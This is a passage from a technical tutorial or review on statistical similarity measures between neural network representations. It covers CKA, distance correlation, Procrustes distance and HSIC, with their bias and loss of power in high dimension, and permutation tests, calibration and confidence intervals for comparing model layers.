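Dimension also affects the size of CKD² itself. If each neuron has variance 1 and both populations have an effective dimension of 100, HSIC(X, X) and HSIC(Y, Y) are each 1/100, so two linearly unrelated populations have a CKD² of 0.02. With 200 inputs and 200 neurons per system, ε is 0.015. Even if C were only 1, the bound would allow a standard deviation of 0.023, which is larger than CKD² itself. The relative error can therefore grow with dimension even if the absolute error does not. The random-network simulations do not show how large the relative error is, because they report the variance divided by CKD² rather than by its square.

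Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the variance by repeatedly resampling both inputs and neurons, but this becomes unreliable when CKD is close to 0.

Dropping the division also removes CKA's fixed scale. Suppose the second model is a copy of the first with all its activations doubled. CKA is 1, but doubling the activations quadruples the kernel, so CKD² is (4 − 1)² = 9 times HSIC(X, X). A linearly unrelated model with the same HSIC with itself as the first would have a CKD² of only 2 times HSIC(X, X), so the copy would seem further away than the unrelated model. Rescaling each table first would fix this example, but dividing by an estimated scale would bring back a ratio. CKD also has no fixed maximum. For linearly unrelated tables, CKD² equals HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y), which differs from pair to pair, so a CKD² of 0.02 can mean that one pair is nearly identical and that another has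 no linear relation. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to scale is a limitation and do not recommend CKD over other measures in general.

### Procrustes distance and the number of neurons

Extra neurons make the Procrustes shape distance harder to estimate. This distance is the root-mean-square distance between matching rows after the best rotation. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) analyses it for networks whose neurons are all observed, so only the inputs are a sample. The plug-in estimate fits the rotation to those inputs. With 100 neurons, a rotation has 4,950 adjustable angles, so it can partly match the noise and make unrelated representations look closer than they are.

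Pospisil and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the error in the squared distance per neuron is at most on the order of p/√n, where p is the number of neurons in each network and n is the number of inputs. They also construct a case in which the error is on the order of √(p/n). Doubling the number of neurons can therefore require between two and four times as many inputs for the same accuracy. In the constructed case, the plug-in estimate is below the true squared distance by a fraction of about 0.85 × √(p/n), which is 8.5% for 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs. Keeping the error at 8.5% with 4,096 neurons would take about 410,000 inputs.

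In the bound for CKD, each neuron is another random draw from a population and improves an average, whereas in the bound for the Procrustes distance, each neuron adds a dimension that the rotation has to align. Pospisil and colleagues reduce the bias with an estimator that approximates the distance from unbiased estimates of the moments of the squared singular values of the cross-covariance matrix. The user can limit the remaining bias, but a stricter limit increases the variance.

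## Which nonlinear relations can be detected in high dimension

A test can detect a dependence only if the population distance correlation is large compared with the noise in the estimate. The corrected estimators of the last two sections do not remove this noise. For many nonlinear relations, the population value shrinks as the number of columns grows, while the noise stays the same size. With a few hundred rows, distance correlation may then detect little besides linear relations.

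### How large a signal must be

Han and Shen (2021), in *Generalized kernel distance covariance in high dimensions*, proved that for jointly normal data with large n, p and q, the power of the distance correlation test depends only on n·dCor²/√2. This is the population value measured in units of √2/n, the standard deviation of the corrected estimate for unrelated tables. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate 1.64 standard deviations above 0, so a power of 0.8 requires a population value of about 2.5 standard deviations. That gives a rule of thumb:

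rows needed for a power of 0.8 ≈ 3.5 / dCor²

With 200 prompts, the population dCor² must therefore be at least about 0.018.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that kernel tests can lose power as dimension grows, because the value to be detected can shrink even though the error in estimating it does not grow. Many researchers had taken the lack of growth in error as a sign that the tests work well in high dimension, which the paper argues confuses estimation with testing.

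They also point out that a simulation can show power rising or falling with dimension, depending on how the signal changes as columns are added. For a fair comparison, they propose holding the mutual information between X and Y constant. In one experiment, they kept 4 or 8 off-diagonal entries of the joint covariance matrix non-zero while adding unrelated normal columns. The power of distance correlation fell, and the bias-corrected version did no better than the plug-in version.

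Sparse signals are hard to detect even when the relation is linear, as it was in that experiment. If one column of X equals one column of Y, and all the other columns are independent with the same variance, dCor² is about 1/√(pq). With 1,000 columns in each table, that is 0.001, and by the rule of thumb, detecting it takes 3,500 rows. Nonlinear relations are even harder to detect, because high dimension weakens their signal even when every column is involved.

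### From distances to covariances

Zhu and colleagues explain this loss with a Taylor expansion. Let τ² be the average squared distance between two rows of X, and let L be the relative amount by which a particular squared distance differs from that average:

L = (|X − X′|² − τ²) / τ²

The distance itself is then

|X − X′| = τ√(1 + L) ≈ τ(1 + L/2 − L²/8)

With 4,096 independent standard normal columns, L typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so the L² term is about half a percent of the L term. The square root is therefore almost a straight line over such a narrow range of distances.

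If we drop the L² term, each distance is a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance. Double centring removes the constant and turns the squared distance into −2 times the dot product of the centred rows. What remains is −(X · X′)/τ, where X and X′ now stand for the centred rows. The same steps apply to Y. Averaging the product of the two centred distances then gives

dCov² ≈ (1/(τ_X τ_Y)) Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(xᵢ, yⱼ)²

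where dCov² is the squared distance covariance. The sum is linear HSIC. After normalization, dCor² is therefore approximately linear CKA, and a relation that leaves every column of X uncorrelated with every column of Y contributes nothing to it.

The argument also applies to HSIC with the Gaussian or Laplacian kernel when the median rule sets the bandwidth. Both kernels are smooth functions of the distance divided by the bandwidth, so they are also nearly linear over a narrow range of distances. The slope multiplies the whole HSIC sum, and the normalization in CKA cancels it. In this limit, corrected dCor², debiased Gaussian CKA and debiased linear CKA converge to the same number.

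The nonlinear information is in the L² term. It contains (X · X′)², which expands into products such as xᵢxⱼ and squares such as xᵢ². These terms never disappear completely, so the population value is still zero only under independence.

### What the expansion assumes

Zhu and colleagues assume that the variances of the columns stay between fixed positive limits and that L shrinks quickly as columns are added. The second assumption requires weak dependence among the columns of each table. If all 4,096 columns rose and fell together, distances would vary as widely as they do for a single column, and the expansion would fail.

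The number of rows, n, also matters. One version of the theorem keeps n fixed while p and q grow without limit. In the other, n also grows, but for independent columns p and q must grow faster than n². With 200 prompts, n² is 40,000, about ten times the width of the first model in the running example. Distance correlation may therefore detect some nonlinear relations in that example that it would miss in the theorem's limit.

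Zhang and colleagues studied the ground between low dimension and this limit by keeping the higher-order terms. Let s₁ and s₂ be the lowest orders at which the tables are related, so that some product of s₁ columns of X correlates with some product of s₂ columns of Y, and no products of lower order correlate. A column may appear more than once in a product, so x₁² has order 2. For weakly dependent columns, their condition for the power to approach 1 is that

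p^(s₁−1) × q^(s₂−1) grows more slowly than n

A linear relation has s₁ = s₂ = 1, so the left side is 1 and dimension does not limit detection. Each additional order multiplies the left side by p or q. When both p and q exceed n, only linear relations satisfy the condition.

Gao and colleagues proved that distance correlation can detect purely nonlinear dependence when p and q are equal and grow more slowly than √n. In their theorem, X has a symmetric distribution and each column of Y is a symmetric function of the matching column of X, such as its square. Every covariance between a column of X and a column of Y is then zero, but dCor² is at least of order 1/p.

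### Three relations with 1,000 columns

Suppose X has 1,000 independent standard normal columns and Y also has 1,000 columns. We can compare three ways each column of Y might depend on the matching column of X.

Suppose the relation is linear, with yⱼ equal to xⱼ plus independent noise with the same variance as xⱼ. Matching columns then have a squared correlation of 0.5, and dCor² is also about 0.5, however many columns there are. The rule of thumb gives about 7 rows, which is too few for the approximation to be precise. However, Zhu and colleagues simulated this relation with 10 rows and 30 columns and found a power of 0.94.

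If yⱼ = xⱼ², then s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, so the condition of Zhang and colleagues requires n to far exceed 1,000. The theorem of Gao and colleagues also covers this relation but requires n to far exceed 1,000², or 1,000,000.

The two results differ because Zhang and colleagues' condition takes HSIC to be as large as its order permits, but HSIC is smaller in this column-by-column relation. Both proofs also rely on √n·dCor² becoming large. Han and Shen call this requirement much stronger than necessary, since for normal data n·dCor² only needs to become large.

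Carrying the expansion one order further gives a dCor² of about 1/p for this relation, or 0.001, so by the rule of thumb about 3,500 rows are needed. Han and Shen's proof does not cover nonlinear relations, but their formula agrees fairly well with simulations by Zhu and colleagues. With 30 columns, it predicts a power of 0.17 for 30 rows and 0.41 for 60, and the simulated values were 0.19 and 0.35. So the threshold of 1,000 is about right here, although columns with other distributions can need more rows. If the xⱼ are uniform between −1 and 1, dCor² is only about 0.3/p, so about 11,500 rows are needed.

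**Shared magnitudes.** Let yⱼ equal xⱼ with its sign redrawn at random, independently for every entry. Each table then determines the magnitude of every entry in the other, but not its sign. Here s₁ = s₂ = 2, so n must far exceed 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 to meet the condition, which is sufficient but far from necessary. Matching rows have the same length, which affects their distances to all the other rows, and the expansion gives a dCor² of about 1/(16p). About 56,000 rows would then be enough, still far more than most comparisons of models have.

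| Relation | s₁, s₂ | Condition of Zhang and colleagues | dCor² for normal columns | Rows for a power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with equal noise | 1, 1 | No limit from dimension | 0.5 | About 7 |
| Square | 2, 1 | n far above 1,000 | 0.001 | About 3,500 |
| Shared magnitudes, random signs | 2, 2 | n far above 1,000,000 | 0.00006 | About 56,000 |

Gao and colleagues proved that p²/n → 0 is sufficient for detecting nonlinear dependence, but they did not prove that it is necessary. *Paired Sample Tests for High-dimensional Uncorrelatedness via Random Integration* (2026) treats it as a requirement and therefore tests only for correlation in high dimension. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 20 columns per table and 100 rows, p² was four times n, yet distance correlation detected a noisy quadratic relation 84% of the time.

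### Power in simulations

The same simulations by Zhang and colleagues show how quickly power falls. They fixed the sample size at 100, gave both tables, X and Y, the same number of columns, and ran each test 500 times at the 5% level. The linear and quadratic relations linked matching columns, with added noise. In the fourth-order relation, each column of X on its own was independent of Y, but Y determined how strongly neighbouring columns of X correlated, and the sign of that correlation was random.

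| Columns per table | Linear, dCor | Quadratic, dCor | Quadratic, Laplacian HSIC | Fourth-order, dCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

A test with no ability to detect the relation would have a power of 0.05. The fourth-order relation was practically undetectable even with 6 columns, which fits the theory because 6³ = 216 exceeds 100. A non-significant result from such a test is therefore little evidence about whether relations of this kind exist, even in what most people would call low dimension.

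### One column against thousands

Interpretability researchers may also compare a layer's activations with a single number per prompt, such as a sentiment score. The population dCor can then be close to 0 even when the activations determine the score exactly.

Suppose X has p independent standard normal columns and Y is the first of them. Distances in Y depend on only one of the p directions that contribute about equally to distances in X. For large p, dCor² is about 0.89/√p, and linear CKA is exactly 1/√p. With 4,096 columns, dCor is 0.12 and linear CKA is 0.016. Rotating X does not change these values, so they hold for any score that a linear probe could read perfectly from activations distributed like X.

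A test could still detect this relation with about 250 prompts. A nonlinear relation is again much harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 100 rows, the power of distance correlation fell from 0.97 at p = 30 to 0.18 at p = 1,000 when Y was a noisy sum of the squared columns of X. A low dCor between a wide table and a narrow one is therefore poor evidence that the wide table lacks the information.

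### When the effective dimension is low

These calculations mostly assume that all columns vary independently, which makes them too pessimistic for typical activations. Zhang and colleagues allow for dependence within a table by replacing p with p^κ in their condition, where κ is smaller when columns vary together. Under their assumptions, 1/p^κ is proportional to the average squared dot product of two centred rows, after scaling by the bandwidth. With the median rule, p^κ is proportional to the effective dimension.

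Nonlinear relations are much easier to detect when the effective dimension is low. Suppose each table has d equally active directions, related as in the example of the square. With 200 prompts, the power is about 0.88 if d is 50, 0.17 if d is 200 and 0.05 if d is 4,096. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with y = x², 60 rows and 30 columns, correlations between neighbouring columns of X reduced its effective dimension from 30 to about 11, and the power of distance covariance rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

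The same point weakens an inference that Zhang and colleagues drew from real data. They compared the monthly returns of 224 raw-material companies and 214 energy companies over 23 months. Gaussian HSIC gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because both tables had far more columns than rows, they concluded that the dependence was linear, and they found pairs of companies whose returns had a strong linear relation.

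However, shares in the same sector tend to rise and fall together, so the effective dimension may be low enough for HSIC to respond to nonlinear dependence too. The RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA, gave a much larger p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the linear approximation were accurate, the two tests should have given similar p-values, unless these were computed by different procedures.

A low effective dimension helps detect nonlinear relations only among the directions with the most variance. These few directions largely determine the distances between points, so a quadratic relation confined to the weaker directions goes undetected.

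A simple check is to measure how much the pairwise distances vary. If their standard deviation is only about 1% of their mean, dCor can reveal hardly anything that linear CKA does not. For normal data, this ratio is about 1/√(2d), where d is the effective dimension, so it is about 10% for d = 50 and 1% for d = 4,096.

### Adding up or maximising over pairs of columns

Zhu and colleagues propose computing the distance covariance for every pair of columns and summing the results. Each calculation involves only two columns, so the distances vary widely and the test can still detect curvature. In their simulation of y = x² with 60 rows and 30 independent columns, this marginal test had a power of 1, compared with 0.35 for the joint test. It was slightly less powerful than the joint test on linear relations, with a power of 0.85 compared with 0.94 for 10 rows and 30 columns.

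*High-Dimensional Independence Testing via Maximum and Average Distance Correlations* (Shen and Dong, 2020) compares the average of the pairwise scores with their maximum. The average suits many weak relations, and the maximum suits a few strong ones. The paper's approximations allow a rough comparison for two tables with 1,000 independent columns each, where a related pair follows a parabola with x spread evenly around 0 and has a squared dCor of 0.24. If all 1,000 matching pairs are related, the average needs about 15 rows for a power of 0.8. If just one pair is related, the average needs nearly 15,000 rows, because that pair's score is averaged with those of about a million others. The maximum has a 50% chance of detecting that single pair with about 120 rows.

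In Shen and Dong's simulations, the maximum usually did best, followed by the average and then the joint test. No simulation had more than 10 related pairs, which gave the maximum an advantage.

Their results on real data were less clear-cut. They tested 318 peptide levels in blood plasma against cancer type in 11 comparisons, and earlier work suggested that all 11 should be significant. At the 5% level, the joint test missed three and the average missed one. The maximum missed three with their fast approximation and two after they replaced doubtful p-values with ones from permutation tests.

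All pairwise methods can miss dependence that involves several columns at once. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x₁x₂. Together x₁ and x₂ determine y, but each is independent of y on its own, so every pairwise score has a population value of 0. Gao and colleagues give a simulated example in which the marginal sum has less power than the joint test because much of the dependence goes beyond single pairs of columns. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that with a fixed number of rows, no test can detect every kind of dependence between high-dimensional tables.

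Rotating a table of representations can also make pairwise scores lose a relation, as it can for the column-by-column correlations in the first section, but it leaves the joint dCor unchanged. Pairwise methods therefore make most sense when individual columns have a meaning, as in a table of attribution scores for named features. They also require a lot of computation, with 8.4 million separate distance covariances in the running example.

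### Reducing the dimension first

The random projections that Edelmann and colleagues describe save computing time but do not recover the lost power. The average length of a vector's projection onto a random line is proportional to the vector's length, so averaging the squared distance covariance over all pairs of random lines gives the squared distance covariance of the full vectors, multiplied by a constant.

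Principal component analysis can make a quadratic relation easier to detect. If the 10 highest-variance components of each table are kept and rescaled to equal variance, a quadratic relation between them would have a dCor² of roughly 0.1, which a test on 200 prompts would almost certainly detect. The components are computed for each table separately, without using the pairing, so this step cannot create a relation between the tables. But it selects components by their variance, so it may discard the ones that the two models share, and the result applies only to the components kept. The number of components also needs to be fixed in advance, because trying several and reporting the highest score would inflate the false-positive rate.

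### Changing the kernel or bandwidth

Reddi and colleagues found one case in which bandwidths far larger than the median rule gives improved power. They used a Laplacian kernel to test whether two samples came from the same distribution, when the distributions differed only in the mean of one column. Power still fell as dimension increased at every bandwidth they tried. With normal distributions and a Gaussian kernel, the median rule was the best choice.

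A wider bandwidth is unlikely to help detect nonlinear dependence, since it brings HSIC closer to its linear version. The nonlinear signal depends on how strongly the kernel curves relative to its slope at the typical distance. For a Gaussian kernel, this ratio is inversely proportional to the square of the bandwidth, so halving the bandwidth quadruples the ratio. A narrower bandwidth should therefore strengthen the nonlinear signal, but if it is too narrow, each prompt is similar only to itself and noise dominates the signal.

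The shape of the kernel matters for the same reason. At the median bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel and plain distance have the same relative curvature, and the Laplacian kernel has twice as much. This is consistent with the simulations of y = x² by Zhu and colleagues with 60 rows and 30 independent columns, where the power was 0.78 for the Laplacian kernel, 0.36 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.35 for distance covariance. The Laplacian kernel takes no more computation, and its score also stays the same when the data are rotated. However, its power still falls as columns are added, and was down to 0.28 against the noisy quadratic relation with 200 columns and 100 rows.

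## Testing a score against chance

The null baseline is the average score for unrelated tables, so unrelated tables often score above it. A permutation test estimates how often they would score at least as high as the observed pair.

### The permutation test

The test works with any similarity score.

1. Compute the score s of the true pairing of X and Y.
2. Put the rows of Y in a random order, leave X as it is, and compute the score again.
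3. Repeat step 2 until there are K shuffled scores.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores that are at least s) / (K + 1).

The added 1s count the true pairing as one of the K + 1 orderings. Without them, unrelated data would give p = 0 about one time in 20 when K = 19. With them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), which is 0.005 for 199 shuffles and 0.002 for 500. This limit matters when a researcher tests many pairs of models. For 204 pairs, a Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 204, so a pair can only be significant with at least 4,079 shuffles.

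A p-value computed from random orderings is an estimate. If all possible orderings would give p = 0.05, the estimate from 200 random ones has a standard deviation of 0.015. Very small samples can also have too few orderings to give a small p-value. For the four points on a parabola, 8 of the 24 orderings tie for the highest dCor, so no pairing of those values could have a p-value below 1/3. The true pairing ties for the lowest dCor, so its p-value is 1.

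Gröger and colleagues give the standard proof that the test is valid. If the tables are unrelated and their rows are interchangeable, the true pairing is just one more random pairing. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores, so p is at most 0.05 in at most 5% of cases. (Ties only make p larger.)

A permutation test is valid even when the score is biased. Shuffling changes neither the size of the tables nor the correlations within them, so the shuffled scores have the same bias as the original. A plug-in dCor of 0.98 between two wide, unrelated tables is not significant, because the shuffled tables also score about 0.98. The p-value depends only on where the original score ranks among the shuffled ones, so dCor and its square give the same p-value. So do HSIC and CKA with the same kernels, because shuffling doesn't change CKA's denominator.

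The test needs little computation because a shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of an existing distance or kernel matrix. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. With linear CKA, 200 shuffles took them 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on one graphics card.

### The dCor t-test

For tables with many columns, Székely and Rizzo derived a test that needs no shuffling. Let R be the bias-corrected estimate of dCor² and let ν = n(n − 3)/2. The test statistic is

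T = √(ν − 1) × R / √(1 − R²)

If X and Y are unrelated, the distribution of T approaches Student's t with ν − 1 degrees of freedom as the number of columns in both tables grows, even if n stays as low as 4. The proof assumes that the columns of each table are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, or at least that they are interchangeable.

Here ν is the number of free entries in a U-centred distance matrix. There are n(n − 1)/2 distances, and U-centring forces each of the n rows to sum to zero, which leaves n(n − 3)/2 free entries. With n = 30, that is 435 − 30 = 405. R is the cosine of the angle between two such matrices, and the cosine between two random directions in 405 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√405, or about 0.05. R must therefore exceed about 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level when n = 30, but only 0.012 when n = 200.

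Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that debiased CKA, which includes R as a special case, averages 0 over all shuffles and that its square averages exactly 2/(n(n − 3)), or 1/ν. The spread of 0.05 at 30 rows therefore holds for shuffled data with any number of columns, even strongly correlated ones.

Székely and Rizzo tried their test on two unrelated tables of normal random numbers, X and Y, each with 30 rows and 30 columns. R was 0.044 and T was 0.88, which gives p = 0.19. Of 1,000 repetitions, 4.6% were significant at the 5% level. When Y was X plus noise with twice the variance of X, all 1,000 were significant.

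However, the distribution assumed by the t-test can have the correct spread but the wrong shape. When the data have few effective directions, the shuffled scores have a long upper tail, so the t-test finds too many significant results. In the extreme case of linear CKA between two single columns, a test at the nominal 5% level would reject about 6.8% of unrelated pairs, and one at the 1% level about 3.8%. The t-test is least accurate for very small p-values, where it would save the most computation because a permutation test needs thousands of shuffles to estimate them. For activations with a low effective dimension, the permutation test is safer.

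Formulas that assume a large sample can also fail when there are few rows. Xu and Yang (2025), in *A distance covariance test of independence in high dimension, low sample size*, study an earlier test of whether all the columns within one table are independent of each other. They explain why its false-positive rate is unsatisfactory in small samples and propose a replacement that remains valid with a fixed number of rows.

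### Rows that are not interchangeable

Shuffling is based on the assumption that every pairing of rows is equally likely if the tables are unrelated. Suppose the 200 prompts cover 20 topics, with 10 prompts on each. Both models will probably place prompts on the same topic close together. The true pairing keeps these groups aligned, but a full shuffle breaks them up, so the test can give a tiny p-value even if the tables have nothing else in common.

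The effect can be large even when the groups are weak. Suppose topic accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each model, the two models arrange the topics in unrelated ways, and each has an effective dimension of about 100. Debiased linear CKA should then average roughly 0.04. Scores from full shuffles have a standard deviation of only 0.007, so 0.04 would look highly significant.

Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantee fails for grouped data, and they recommend either shuffling only within groups or shuffling whole groups. Which is right depends on the question.

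| Data | How to shuffle Y | What a low p-value then suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Several prompts per topic | Move whole topics | The models arrange the topics alike |
| Several prompts per topic | Swap prompts within each topic | The models arrange prompts alike within topics |
| Tokens from several documents | Move whole documents, with their tokens in order | The models arrange the documents alike |
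| A time series, or tokens from one document | Shuffle long blocks, or shift the whole series by a random amount and wrap the end round to the start | The two series agree at matching times |
| The same templates with different words filled in | Reorder the filled-in words, in the same way for every template | The models arrange the words alike |

Shuffling whole groups is easiest when they are the same size, so documents may need to be cut to the same number of tokens. It also means that the effective sample size is the number of groups. Five topics have only 120 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Three documents have only six, so the p-value can't go below about 0.17, however many tokens they contain. Shuffling samples within each topic allows many more orderings, but the test then can't detect agreement about the topics themselves, because every shuffle preserves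 it.

When prompts are built from templates, the rows need to be reordered the same way in every template. If 20 city names each appear in 10 templates, two prompts can share a template or a city. Moving "Paris" to the place of "Rome" in all 10 templates keeps the prompts grouped by both template and city.

For a time series, the blocks should be much longer than the stretch over which values remain correlated. If activations stay correlated for about 20 tokens, blocks of 100 keep most correlated tokens together, and 2,000 tokens provide 20 blocks. Shuffling blocks and shifting the series both assume that the series has no overall trend. For example, two models recorded throughout training both drift, and their drifts can match in the original order even if the models are otherwise unrelated.

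Székely and Rizzo test two time series by cutting windows from both at the same random starting points, treating each window as a row of data, and applying the t-test. For daily returns of 30 stocks over ten years, they used 50 windows of 100 days each. The test statistic T was 15.2 for Intel and Microsoft and −1.45 for Intel and Johnson & Johnson.

They checked the false-positive rate on white noise, whose values are independent from one day to the next. The rate was close to the nominal level unless the windows together contained many more values than the series. White noise is an easy case, however. If both series change slowly, two windows that start a few days apart are similar in each series because they overlap, and this similarity may produce a false positive. Daily stock returns depend little on earlier returns, so the method suits them better than it would suit the activations for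 consecutive tokens.

### Turning the test into a calibrated score

Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to rescale the observed score as well as to test it. They sort all K + 1 scores, including the observed one, and take the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With 199 shuffles and α = 0.05, that is the 190th smallest of 200. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

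A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and any score that is not significant becomes 0.

The two pairs of layers described earlier both had a true CKA of 0.25, but their plug-in scores on 200 prompts were about 0.40 and 0.63. Their baselines were 0.20 and 0.50, and their thresholds should be slightly higher, at about 0.21 and 0.51. Calibration removes the apparent difference, giving about 0.24 for both pairs.

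The earlier approximation for the plug-in score of related tables explains the close match with debiased CKA that Gröger and colleagues found. Solving the approximation for the true value gives (s − baseline)/(1 − baseline), which is the calibration formula with the average shuffled score in place of the threshold.

Because the threshold lies above that average, calibration underestimates the true value. The difference is small with 200 prompts, but with 30 a debiased score of 0.25 would become about 0.18. Gröger and colleagues also tested subtracting the average instead, which removed the inflation too. This is better for estimating strength because the result doesn't depend on the chosen significance level. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores worked less well when those scores were skewed.

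### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs. If the models were unrelated and the scores were independent, about 38 would be significant at the 5% level, and the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, which lowers the effective number of comparisons, but the highest score still tends to increase with the number of layers.

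Gröger and colleagues account for the search over layers by repeating it in every shuffle. Each time, they apply one random order to the rows of all layers of the second model, recompute all 768 scores, and keep the maximum. They then compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima to get the p-value and threshold. Using the same order for every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the shuffled search has as many effective comparisons as the real one.

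They tested this on pairs of artificial models whose layers were pure noise, with eight times as many columns as rows. The highest plug-in CKA was greater with 128 layers per model than with 2. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum left some inflation, but recomputing the maximum for each shuffle removed it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure for neighbour overlap and for a score that compares which pairs of inputs are linked in the shortest network connecting all the inputs.

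A significant maximum shows that at least one pair of layers is related. To find out which, a researcher can compare each pair's debiased score with the shuffled maxima. Plug-in scores work poorly for this because pairs with high baselines would dominate the maxima and hide a real relation in another pair.

### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum score can reverse a trend across model sizes. The layer pair with the highest score may not have the highest baseline, so calibration may subtract one pair's chance level from another pair's score.

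Suppose each of two language models has two layers, and we compare both layers with the same vision model. The plug-in scores and baselines are:

| | Layer 1: score (baseline) | Layer 2: score (baseline) | Maximum after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.40 (0.10) | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.25 |
| Large model | 0.45 (0.10) | 0.38 (0.35) | 0.15 |

The maximum comes from layer 1, where similarity rises with model size. Calibrating that layer alone gives 0.33 for the small model and 0.39 for the large one. But the threshold for the maximum is close to the highest baseline, which comes from layer 2 and rises from 0.20 for the small model to 0.35 for the large one, so the calibrated maximum falls.

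If the small model's maximum score exceeds its highest baseline, then, ignoring random variation, a rising trend reverses when 1 minus the highest baseline shrinks by a larger factor than 1 minus the maximum score. In the table, 1 minus the highest baseline falls from 0.80 to 0.65, while 1 minus the maximum score falls from 0.60 to 0.55. This can happen in real model families because baselines for plug-in CKA rise with a layer's effective dimension. It can't happen for neighbour overlap or debiased CKA if the scores differ clearly, because each of these measures has the same baseline for every layer pair.

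Shi and colleagues tested this by comparing four families of language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 image–caption pairs. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
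| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold was close to the highest baseline. In Pythia, the only family that kept its trend, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.006. Shi and colleagues also forecast the thresholds for OpenLLaMA and Pythia from each model's features alone. Using these forecasts and the raw scores, they made predictions about the order after calibration for 382 of 391 comparisons, and all of them were correct. The trends of neighbour overlap and debiased CKA changed by at most 0.06.

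This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in real models, but weaker evidence about whether larger models really become more similar. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so no trend in them could have a p-value below 1/6. At two layers chosen in advance, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families, but only with one way of preprocessing the activations. With the average shuffled score subtracted, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer was 0.70 with that preprocessing but −1.00 when the activations were only scaled to unit length.

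Two further results don't fit the explanation well. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum should prevent the mismatch, but the LLaMA-1 trend still reversed, to −0.88, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. Gröger and colleagues combined three model families, ranked the models by capability instead of size, and found that calibration reduced the trend in debiased CKA from 0.65 to −0.01. Debiased CKA has a baseline of 0 at every layer, so differences in baselines can't explain that drop.

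The p-value of the maximum remains valid despite this objection, but the objection makes calibrated maxima of plug-in CKA a poor basis for ranking models. They are therefore poor evidence that convergence in CKA disappears after calibration, and a reversed trend is equally poor evidence that larger models become less similar. It is better to use debiased CKA and either choose the layers in advance or choose them on half of the prompts and compute the score on the other half.

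### Significance and strength

A p-value measures the evidence that a relation exists, which depends on the number of prompts as well as the strength of the relation. A corrected dCor² of 0.02 is 0.4 standard deviations above 0 with 30 prompts, 2.8 with 200 and about 140 with 10,000. The t-test would give a p-value of about 0.34 with 30 prompts and 0.002 with 200.

Gröger and colleagues compared 204 vision–language pairs. Every pair was significant, and most had p-values near 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. Those p-values cannot show which models are most alike. Judging that requires a corrected score and an estimate of its error.

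The spread of the shuffled scores measures how much the score varies when the tables are unrelated, so it does not estimate the error in the observed score. Suppose X and Y are single, normally distributed columns with a squared correlation of 0.4. With 200 rows, the squared sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.054, but the debiased score has a standard deviation of only 0.007 over the shuffles. Error bars based on the shuffles would therefore be nearly eight times too narrow.

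### Confidence intervals

Confidence intervals usually come from the bootstrap, which draws n rows from the sample with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. It works badly here because some prompts appear more than once in each bootstrap sample. A prompt and its copy are at distance 0 in both tables, so they restore the perfect agreement that the bias correction removed from the diagonal. The unbiased estimate of HSIC, averaged over all bootstrap samples, equals the plug-in estimate. For two unrelated tables with an effective dimension of 50 and 200 prompts, the bootstrapped values of debiased linear CKA would centre on about 0.20, although the true value is 0.

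Bootstrapping the plug-in score doesn't solve the problem when the tables are close to independent. HSIC is a sum of squared covariances, and the squared mean of a single column shows the same problem more simply. If the column has a true mean of 0 and variance 1, its squared sample mean averages 1/n. Bootstrap means scatter around that sample mean instead of around 0, so their squares average about 2/n, which doubles the bias. More data doesn't help, because the bias and the spread of the estimate both shrink in proportion to 1/n. The bootstrap distribution also has the wrong shape. Székely and Rizzo note that, for independent tables with a fixed number of columns, n times the squared distance covariance approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which is skewed and never negative.

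For clearly related tables, the jackknife is a better choice because it creates no duplicates. It leaves out one prompt at a time and recomputes the corrected score, which gives n scores sᵢ with mean s̄. The standard error is

√[ ((n − 1)/n) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

and the score plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% interval. If the prompts come in groups, the researcher should leave out one whole group at a time and replace n with the number of groups.

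Near independence, the jackknife interval is also unreliable, because the errors are not normally distributed. It is better to report the permutation p-value and the smallest relation the test would probably have detected. With 200 prompts and a power of 0.8, the rule of thumb for normal data gives a smallest detectable dCor² of about 0.018.

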